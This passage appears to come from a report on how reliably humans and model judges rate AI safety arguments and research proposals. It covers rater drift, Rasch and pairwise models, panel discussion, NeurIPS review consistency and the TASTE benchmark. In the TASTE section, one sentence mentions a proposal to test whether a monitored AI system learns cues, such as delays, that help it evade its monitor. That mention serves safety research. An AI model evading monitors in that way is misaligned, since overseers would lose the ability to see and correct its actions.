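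It's hard to predict how order will affect ratings of AI safety arguments. After reading ten weak critiques by a model, a judge may overrate a good one by a researcher or, if tired, score it like the other ten. Giving each judge a different random order stops the same texts from benefiting every time, though both effects remain.

### Fatigue and drift

The evidence that fatigue harms marking is weak. In 1960, Farrell and Gilbert looked at undergraduate scripts that examiners had marked in alphabetical order, and found that very high and very low grades were slightly more common in the second half of the alphabet. They had predicted this from either fatigue or growing confidence, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Morrissy found no important change in reliability over the marking period in four school exams in 2000. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*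 (2022), a study of 1,329 raters in a US testing programme, found that evening raters were slightly less accurate than daytime raters. Tiredness may explain this, but raters could choose their shifts, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Drift is better documented. In a study published in 2000, Congdon and McQueen had 16 trained examiners mark writing over seven days and, at the end, re-mark scripts from the first day. Ten of the 16 had a significantly different severity on the last day. In 1991, Myford found that experts' severity changed over a month of judging school drama performances, that theatre enthusiasts' changed nearly twice as much, and that novices' changed nearly twice as much again. This is one of the few results that suggest experts have a real advantage, though in stability rather than accuracy.

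Over longer periods, the same reader can give the same essay very different scores. In 1984, White reported on readers at California State University who scored the same two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale. The table compares their consistency with what random scoring would produce if all six scores were equally likely.

| Difference between the two readings | Readers' scores | Random scores |
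|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| At most one point | 58% | 44% |
| At most two points | 83% | 67% |

Two essays are too few to show how consistent the readers usually were, and these may have been unusually hard to score. But a one-point change could turn a pass into a fail.

Some judges drift toward harsher scores and others toward more generous ones. Coffman and Kurfman found that markers of history papers were harsher on the second day than on the first. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, readers of short stories became more generous over two weeks. The stories came in random order, so the later ones weren't better on average. The same research found that the judges of a television dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, but the dancers may have improved.

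A group's average can also stay the same while its members change. The US study found no overall change in accuracy over time, but individual raters varied significantly from day to day. In Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011), novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate overall when scoring an English essay, but individuals varied significantly. Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) found that some raters' accuracy changed as they scored an American literature exam taken at the end of high school, while others started using particular scores differently. Checking only average severity could miss both changes. Simulations in Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (2011) suggest that scoring suffers more when raters get worse at telling good answers from bad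 than when their severity changes.

For large tests, the effect of drift can be tiny. Measurement Incorporated, an American scoring company, reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that several years of drift changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because each student answers many questions and different raters' errors partly cancel. If only one judge rates a critique, no other judge's errors can offset theirs.

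### What training and feedback change

Cushing Weigle found that training reduces differences in severity but does not eliminate them. The choice of sample texts can also affect severity. NFER describes a study by Baird and colleagues in which three groups of 15 experienced examiners marked the same 150 essays. One group first received examples from the middle of each mark band, another received examples that only just reached each band, and the third received none. The examples did not make marking more accurate, but examiners who saw mid-band examples marked more harshly, perhaps because they mistook these examples for the minimum standard. Someone training judges of AI safety arguments should therefore say whether an example rated 0.5 is typical of that score or only just deserves it.

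Markers sometimes improve as they mark more scripts. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009) analysed checks on markers of a national English writing test in 2008. On the shorter task, new markers started 0.9 of a mark too harsh and had become half a mark more generous by the fifth check. Experienced markers started 0.4 too harsh and became a quarter of a mark more generous. But all the markers knew they were being checked and could lose the work if they did badly, so their ordinary marking may have been worse.

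It is less clear whether feedback causes such improvement. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the raters' team leaders. The raters drifted towards the average, but a planned test of whether the feedback caused this did not succeed. Other studies of feedback have had mixed results. In one, Pinot de Moira found that examiners who were lenient in early checks were sometimes harsh in late ones, perhaps because they had overcorrected.

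*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) explains that correcting a consistently harsh examiner's marks by a fixed amount no longer works if the examiner changes standard part-way through in response to feedback. Anyone who gives feedback therefore needs to record its date and estimate the judge's severity separately before and after.

### How to catch drift, and what it costs

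Examination boards mix seeded texts, for which experts have already agreed a score, with ordinary ones. In the US study, seeded texts made up 5% of the responses raters scored, and raters could not easily recognise them. Raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Two raters also independently scored 15% of responses. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007), each ordinary essay had only one reader, so the seeded essays also provided the only direct comparison between readers.

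All these checks take longer for arguments than for school answers. Under the table's assumptions, a judge spends 10 minutes on each of 100 critiques, or almost 17 hours in total.

| Check | Texts | Extra rating time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded texts | 5 | 50 minutes | Distance from the experts' scores |
| Blind re-rating by the same judge | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Change in that judge |
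| Double marking by another judge | 15 | 2 hours 30 minutes | Differences between the two judges |

Seeded texts appear to take the least time only because the table leaves out the time needed to agree on their scores. At the pace of the LMCA raters' meetings, this would add more than four person-hours for five texts. Large programmes spread that time over many raters (in the US study, each seeded response was scored about 43 times on average), but a project with six judges can't. Its judges may also recognise a text they discussed last month, which makes both seeding and blind re-rating less useful.

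A control chart can show when a judge's standard changes. It plots the judge's average difference from the agreed scores for each date, along with limits that it would rarely cross by chance, usually three standard errors either side of zero. Suppose a judge's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the judge rates five seeded texts a day. The limits are then 0.2 either side of zero. If the judge becomes 0.1 more generous, which is a large change, the chart will detect it on only about 7% of days. Adding up the differences over many days would detect the change sooner, though still not quickly with five texts a day.

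Re-rating old texts can make a judge seem to have drifted when the apparent change comes only from how the auditor picked the texts. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which a judge scores every text 1 or 2 by tossing a coin. An auditor picks 100 old texts, 90 of which originally got a 2. The judge now gives about half of them a 1, so the average falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 and the judge seems to have become harsher. If 80 of the 100 texts had originally got a 1, the average would have risen from 1.2 to about 1.5, and the same judge would have seemed more lenient.

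Real judges are less random, but extreme scores still tend to move towards the middle when someone rates the texts again. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution requires a second score from the original date. For texts that first got a 2, for example, the auditor compares the new scores with the scores a second rater gave at the time. This detected drift well in their simulations, while the usual comparison of averages did not work. They simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 re-rated texts, and re-rating even 50 critiques would take more than eight hours.

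### The many-facet Rasch model

Instead of retraining harsh judges, researchers can estimate how harsh they are and adjust for it. The many-facet Rasch model does this by treating the judge, the text and the criterion as separate influences on each score:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − step k

The left side is the log-odds of getting a particular score rather than the one below it. The step is how hard it is to move up to that score, which can vary along the scale. For example, going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 2 to 3. All the quantities on the right are in logits. When the right side is 0, the two scores are equally likely, and when it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely.

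A computer fits the model by searching for the values that make the actual ratings most probable. Researchers usually set the average severity to 0, because the predictions wouldn't change if every judge were harsher and every text better by the same amount. Judges don't need to rate every text, but shared texts must link them. If two groups of judges have no texts in common, nobody can tell whether one group is harsher or had worse texts.

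Suppose judges A and B both rate a set of shared arguments from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A's ratings average 2.4 and B's average 3.4. A also gives argument X an average of 3.0 across the criteria, and B gives argument Y an average of 3.5.

| | Raw score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, rated by A | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Y, rated by B | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

After the adjustment, X overtakes Y. A Rasch model with equally difficult criteria and evenly spaced steps of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives almost the same result. A's severity is 0.55 and B's is −0.55, so X's quality is 0.55 and Y's is 0, and an average judge would score them 3.5 and 3.0. The model differs from simple addition near the ends of the scale. If B gave an argument 4.8, subtracting half a point would leave 4.3, but the model predicts about 4.7 from an average judge, because even a fairly harsh judge gives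 such a good argument mostly 5s.

The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of severity. X ranks above Y if the real gap in severity between the judges is more than 0.5. If each judge's ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the judges share ten arguments, the estimated gap of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.36. There is then about an 8% chance that the real gap is below 0.5. Noise in the scores for X and Y makes their order even less certain.

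Fit statistics show whether a judge behaves as the model predicts. The model gives each rating an expected score and a variance. The infit statistic is the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores, divided by the sum of the variances. It should be close to 1, and a value of 1.5 means the judge's scores vary 50% more than predicted. The outfit statistic divides each squared difference by its own variance before averaging, so one very surprising score affects it more. A good value doesn't rule out other problems, since Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting central tendency.

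The basic model assumes that severity never changes. To allow for drift, researchers treat time as another facet and estimate each judge's severity separately for each day or week. To link these periods, judges need to rate seeded or shared texts in every one. But suppose four judges link two years of ratings, and two of them are more generous relative to the other two in the second year. The ratings can't show whether the first pair became more generous or the second pair became harsher. Agreed scores settle this only if the experts who set them kept the same standard. According to *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, researchers have developed only a few models for rater effects that change over time.

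The choice of statistical model can also affect the findings. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, analysed marks from English school exams in several ways. For the same geography questions, one method showed small differences between teams of markers and another showed none. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, object that people often use rating scales in ways that violate the assumptions behind simple corrections for a judge's bias. For example, a judge who uses only the ends of the scale is not harsh or generous by a constant amount.

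### An application to AI safety ratings

In 2025, researchers applied a version of the model to 36,400 ratings from 104 people, who each judged whether the AI's part in the same 350 conversations was safe. In those conversations, people had tried to provoke unsafe replies from LaMDA, an early Google language model. The researchers estimated how harmful each conversation seemed and how readily each rater called conversations unsafe, and tested whether that readiness depended on the rater's race, age or gender.

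Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and raters from other groups 33.9%. The model estimated a gap of 1.05 logits between Asian and White raters, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.0. Differences by age and gender were small and not significant. The interval is wide because there were only 21 Asian and 25 White raters. Each rated 350 conversations, which is enough to measure how these 46 people rate, but 46 people are too few to give a precise estimate for Asian and White raters in general.

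The gap also seemed to depend on the topic. The estimate of 1.05 is for gender and sexuality, the baseline topic, and the estimate for health is 0.37, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, using a single severity for each rater would overcorrect on some topics and undercorrect on others. It also isn't obvious that the gap should be corrected at all. Some raters may notice harms that others miss, and adjusting their ratings to match the average would then remove useful information.

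The researchers also simulated teams of raters and recommended diverse teams of eight to ten. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten, and more diverse teams were more reliable. But larger teams also tended to be more diverse, and the simulation covered only 12 combinations, so it is weak evidence that diversity itself improved reliability.

### Comparing two texts at a time

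Severity matters less if judges never give scores. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and says which is better. According to NFER's summary, Pollitt argued for this method in 2012 on the grounds that people are better at comparing two pieces of work than at measuring one against a described standard. Crisp found signs that geography examiners naturally compare candidates even when they have a mark scheme.

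The Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a scale. If x and y are the qualities of texts X and Y, then

chance that X wins = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

Equivalently, the log-odds that X wins are x − y. A text that is one logit better should win 73% of the time, and one two logits better, 88%. A judge with severity s sees the qualities as x − s and y − s, but the difference is still x − y, so severity cancels. This holds even if the judge is harsher today than yesterday, because the judge compares both texts on the same day. Central tendency disappears too, since there is no scale whose ends a judge could avoid. A judge may still favour whichever text comes first, as some model judges do, so it helps to vary the order.

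Comparisons take a lot of reading. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two texts, so 100 critiques would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. At 10 minutes per critique, 500 comparisons would take 167 hours. That is enough time for ten judges to score every critique separately, and averaging their scores would also make the results much more reliable. Comparisons are more efficient when judges can choose the better text much faster than they can score one, or can remember texts from earlier pairs.

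This also makes it misleading to judge ten comparisons per text against a single mark. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* examines the reliability of pairwise comparison and two other methods that combine several markers' judgments, and the time each takes. If such a method beats a single marker, the improvement may come more from the extra markers than from the comparing.

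Some systems try to save time by using adaptive pairing, in which a computer chooses texts that seem close in quality. Close pairs should be more informative, since nobody needs to compare the best essay with the worst. Tom Bramley objected in 2015 that this can make the results look more reliable than they are. A text that wins its first few comparisons by luck gets a high estimate and then meets other texts with high estimates, so it rarely faces the weaker texts that could show the mistake. The estimates end up too spread out. The usual reliability figure is

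reliability = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the estimates)

so an artificially large spread raises it. A safer check is to divide the judges into two groups, have each group compare the texts independently, and see how well the two rankings agree.

Webis (2020) used about 42,000 pairwise comparisons to build Webis-ArgQuality-20, which scores 1,271 arguments on 20 topics for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. If the total counts comparisons on each quality separately, the average argument was compared about 22 times per quality, which falls between Verhavert's two ranges. The published scores are relative, with the average set to zero, so they can show that one argument is better than another but not that either is good. An absolute standard would require including texts of known quality in the comparisons.

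Removing differences in severity doesn't make a hard judgment easy. In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers choosing between proposals at first agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Differences in severity can't explain this, because a judge who is harsh on both proposals can still say which is better. The researchers must have disagreed about the proposals themselves or chosen partly at random.

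### Biases that survive both corrections

Neither method can remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge is a point too generous, the Rasch model treats that as average severity and sets it to zero. This does little harm to a ranking, but it leaves the absolute scores too high. If every judge overrates fluent prose, both models include the extra credit in the text's estimated quality. If fluency gives one of two equally sound arguments a one-logit advantage with every judge, that argument will win 73% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons will make the estimates more precise but won't remove this bias.

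Severity that depends on the conclusion is harder to notice. A judge might be half a logit too harsh on arguments that AI is dangerous and half a logit too generous to arguments that it is safe. If the judge reads equal numbers of both, the average severity is zero and the judge looks unbiased. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove this bias when the two texts reach opposite conclusions, because the judge's severity differs between them and no longer cancels. If the two arguments are equally good, this judge will pick the one that says AI is safe 73% of the time.

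Researchers can sometimes detect judges' bias towards a conclusion by adding a term to the Rasch model for each combination of judge and conclusion. If each judge has rated arguments for both sides, this term will show whether some judges favour one side and some the other. If all the judges favour the same side, the model will give arguments for the other side lower quality estimates. Seeded texts could reveal this shared bias only if the experts who agreed on their scores didn't have it too. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments on belief and logic because they could prove which arguments were valid, whether or not people believed the conclusions. An argument about AI risk usually rests on evidence and analogies that apply to one conclusion but not to its opposite, so researchers can rarely write an argument for the other side and be sure that it is equally strong.

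## Pooling judges through averaging, discussion and filtering

Correcting for severity doesn't remove each judge's random errors. Researchers usually reduce these by averaging scores from more judges, and they can calculate in advance how much this should help. They can also have judges discuss the texts and revise their scores, or keep only the judgments that look most trustworthy. The effects of discussion and filtering are harder to predict.

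### Averaging and voting

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 that predicts the reliability of an average. If r is the reliability of one judge and k is the number of judges, then

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula works because averaging k judges divides the variance of their noise by k but leaves differences in quality unchanged. The second column of the table starts from a reliability of 0.30, close to the median correlation of 0.31 that Diederich and colleagues found between two readers of student papers.

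| Judges | Reliability of the average, if one judge has 0.30 | Accuracy of a majority vote, if one judge is right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 72% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 77% |
| 27 | 0.92 | 90% |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes ten judges. Real reviewers of research are often less reliable than the judges in this example. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research. By the formula, these fields would need 14 to 17 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.80, and three reviewers would reach only 0.41 to 0.47.

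The last column of the table is for judges who vote between two options. The starting figure is 62% accuracy per judge, which is what researchers' 53% agreement on AI safety proposals implies if their errors are independent. A majority of three such judges is right 68% of the time, because all three are right 24% of the time (0.62³) and exactly two are right 44% of the time (3 × 0.62² × 0.38). The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters who are each better than chance becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, but at 62% accuracy it would take about 27 judges for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

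### Errors that judges share

Both calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that quality explains 30% of the variance in one judge's ratings, a bias that all the judges share explains 20%, and individual noise explains the other 50%. Two judges' ratings then have a correlation of 0.50, because quality and the shared bias both make them agree. Averaging ten judges' ratings cuts the noise from 50% to 5% of one judge's original variance, while quality still contributes 30% and the shared bias 20%.

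| Judges | Reported reliability | Share of variance from quality | Share from the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 55% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 59% | 40% |

Averaging the ratings of ten judges raises the share of variance explained by quality from 30% to 55%. But more than a third of the variance in the average comes from bias, so its reliability of 0.91 makes the ratings look more accurate than they are. No number of judges could raise the share from quality above 60%.

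Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error among model judges on a task that has an answer key. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If c is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

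effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

On the main dataset c was 0.39, so the nine model judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions.

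Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided the 100 people. By the same measure, human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours the humans because the answer key was their own majority view, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

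Baig and colleagues combined several judges with discussion and filtering for TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One would test whether an AI system that has operated under monitoring picks up clues, such as delays, that help it evade the monitor.

The ten judges came from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and MATS, a fellowship programme. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

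Each researcher first spent 90 minutes working alone on five questions (15 proposals). The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for 60 minutes before revising its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was a good choice because partners may agree more after a discussion only because one talked the other into a mistake.

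The table shows how often a researcher agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals for the same question was better, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Across all confidence levels, agreement fell by four points after discussion, which could easily be chance. The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise compares all judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. The strong-confidence filter kept 65 of the 353 comparisons, or 18%.

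Discussion may still have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Someone who discovered that they had misread a proposal might change their score and also report less confidence. That would explain why agreement rose among confident judgments and fell among the others. But the rise from 59% to 68% has a margin of error of about 16 points, and there is no obvious reason why discussion would push agreement below 50%, so part of the pattern is probably due to chance.

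Individual researchers' results are also hard to interpret. All seven who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed with the other pair more often on those judgments than on their solo ones. However, four of them contributed four comparisons or fewer, and one contributed 30 of the 58 comparisons, with agreement rising by only two points.

### Was it the discussion or the second opinion?

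Discussing a proposal gives each researcher a second opinion, and averaging two people's scores would do that without a meeting. In an appendix, Baig and colleagues took the judgments researchers had made with strong confidence before discussion and averaged them with their partners' solo scores.

| Method | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
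| Average of the two partners' solo scores | 57% | 44 |
| One researcher, after discussion | 68% | 58 |

Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information that the solo scores don't contain. This is plausible, since a partner can point out a relevant paper or a misread sentence, but the evidence is weak. The 11-point advantage of discussion over averaging has a margin of error of about 19 points. The judges also reported their confidence again after discussion, which gave them a second chance to exclude doubtful judgments, while the averaged scores were not filtered a second time.

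The test was also too small to detect the benefit of averaging. If differences between proposals roughly follow a normal distribution, averaging the ratings of two equally good judges should raise agreement with a third from 59% to only about 61%. Detecting a two-point gain would take thousands of comparisons.

### Why 77% applies to clear cases

Pairs of proposals entered the final benchmark only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The researchers gave a 2 or a 3 in 72% of their ratings, so two-point gaps were uncommon. Only about one in six confident comparisons between proposals for different questions met the two-point requirement. Applying it raised agreement on these comparisons from 64% to 79%.

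These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten pairs. That left the 92 pairs with 77% agreement. When they chose at random which surplus pairs to remove, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals. One researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures how well others can predict that person's taste.

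The filtering makes sense for a benchmark, because a model that disagrees with researchers on a pair they can't agree on themselves has not shown poor judgment. But the 77% figure is weak evidence of how well researchers would agree on proposals in general. Someone choosing between the last two proposals on a shortlist usually faces a close decision. For ordinary pairs, the relevant figures are 53% before discussion and 49% after.

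Filtering by confidence also can't reveal errors that confident people share.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The table's last column gives a judgment about whether a better procedure could remove each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | Could procedure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, with more time or a second reading |
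| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Yes, with a literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes, if the author can clarify it |
| It was unclear how far to reward answering the question | 5% | Yes, with a clearer rubric |
| Different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Mostly not until someone runs the experiment |
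| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No, although a rubric can impose weights |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

A better procedure could therefore remove about 37% of the disagreements, while 44% came from different expectations or values. These shares are approximate, partly because the model Claude Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one. A misunderstanding in a summary could have affected both later steps. The categories also overlap. For example, two researchers may expect different results because one of them knows of an earlier experiment, in which case a literature search would help.

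Even simple written instructions don't always work. The TASTE rubric already required the researchers to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but some still disagreed about it.

The researchers may have had too little time to judge the proposals. They spent about six minutes working on each one alone and four discussing it. Ten minutes is enough to read 250 words carefully, but not to look up earlier work or think through how an experiment might fail. In another set of comparisons, which included human-written proposals and used longer texts, the judges had no discussion stage and agreed only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that those judges would have needed more time as well as a discussion.

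More time would mainly help with misreading, confusing text and unfamiliar literature. It would do less to resolve differences in values, which can persist among people who know the work very well. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Lack of reading time can't explain their disagreement, though co-authors may favour the papers they worked on most.

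### When discussion pulls panels apart

Research on grant panels shows why it matters to compare judges with people outside their discussion. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers of US National Institutes of Health grant applications and divided them into four panels. The panels evaluated applications from the same pool of 25 cancer research projects. Three reviewers scored each application before the meeting. At the meeting, they announced their scores, discussed the application with the panel and scored it again.

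After discussion, reviewers agreed more with the rest of their own panel, but the panels agreed less with each other. Pier and colleagues had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) gives an alpha of 0.08 among reviewers, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels. Each panel reached a fairly solid consensus, but that consensus did not predict what another panel would decide.

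This is partly because reviewers also discussed how to use the scale. One might remark that a colleague's comments were harsher than the score they gave, and the colleague would change the score to match, so each panel could settle on its own standard. The applications were also probably similar in quality, because every project had eventually won funding, and this similarity would lower agreement between panels even if the reviewers judged well.

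Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

Reviewers don't always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of proposals for European research fellowships and grants agreed closely in their independent assessments, which were also close to the score after discussion. It suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. That could explain why the scores were close together, but uniformly good proposals should make it harder to agree on which is best.

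### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its judges by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In the second experiment, in 2021, the committees did not know they were being tested. Almost every paper had at least three reviewers per committee, who read the authors' reply and discussed the paper before an area chair recommended a decision. Each decision already combined several people's judgment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report the second.

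| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but they would often have agreed by chance because they rejected most papers, so kappa is only about 0.35. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the reviews, and the 23% figure includes these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%.

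Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16% if decisions that the area chair considered borderline are counted as consistent with the neighbouring decision. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45% and said the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements were more serious. One committee sometimes found a wrong proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

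The committees' average scores agreed only slightly more after discussion and the authors' replies, with the correlation rising from 0.575 to 0.586. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.575 between averages of three reviewers implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single reviewer.

Cortes and Lawrence are more optimistic about single reviewers. They divided the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for the part that reviewers of a paper shared, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for severity, the shared part is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half the variance, which they considered consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But 0.50 is the correlation their model predicts between two single reviewers, and for averages of three reviewers it predicts 0.75. The committees agreed much less than that, perhaps because reviewers on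 the same committee influenced one another, and the model counted some of the resulting agreement as shared recognition of quality.

Selecting only the very best papers made the results more arbitrary. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only 3 were on both lists. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, and again agreed on only 3. If AI safety reviewers behave similarly, they will agree much more about which proposals to reject than about which few are outstanding or dangerous.

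Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores had predicted citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers could identify poor papers but not good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations partly measure popularity. The result still fits the other evidence that large differences in quality are much easier to judge than small ones.

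Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency, since it prevents the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time.

### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting experts' estimates while limiting how much the experts influence one another. The best known is the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A newer version is called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Experts research a question and give a private estimate, then compare and discuss their answers, often with a facilitator. They then make a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the organisers average the results. Baig and colleagues used a similar procedure, but they discussed proposals in pairs and kept the scores separate.

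Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018) tested IDEA on questions whose answers became known later. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The table gives the median error on a scale where 0 is perfect.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
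|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Averages of groups of five to nine people | 0.032 | 0.027 |

In Hemming and colleagues' study, averaging reduced the error by about a quarter and discussion reduced it further. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure for individuals includes 18 participants who dropped out before the second round. Even so, this is better evidence for discussion than a rise in agreement would be, because the researchers compared the estimates with what actually happened.

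Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up ambiguous wording, a problem similar to the misreadings and confusing text in the AI safety discussions. Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted people's accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about filtering by confidence, although confidence in a particular judgment may be more informative than a general rating of one's knowledge.

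IDEA could help most with disagreements about what an experiment will find. Besides scoring a proposal, researchers could estimate the probability that its technique will work on a larger model, and the organisers could check those estimates against the results of projects that go ahead. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends a similar approach for journals, and notes that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which published findings will replicate. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for researchers who run rare-disease trials, warns that the procedure cannot guarantee accurate beliefs, and recommends testing those beliefs against the trial data once available.

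Disagreements about importance are harder, because running the experiment may not settle them. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* describes a peer-review trial in which reviewers scored the quality and impact of manuscripts separately. Impact scores varied more, and the paper recommends using more reviewers for impact than for quality. Doing the same for AI safety proposals would make the average rating of importance more stable, but there would still be no later measurement to compare it with.

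## Judging debate transcripts

Adding judges reduces random error but doesn't correct for a flaw in an argument that all of them miss. Debate is meant to expose such flaws by adding an opponent who knows as much as the argument's author and has a reason to look for them. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on human judges in several experiments, almost always with questions whose answers the researchers knew and the judges did not.

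### What the judge does

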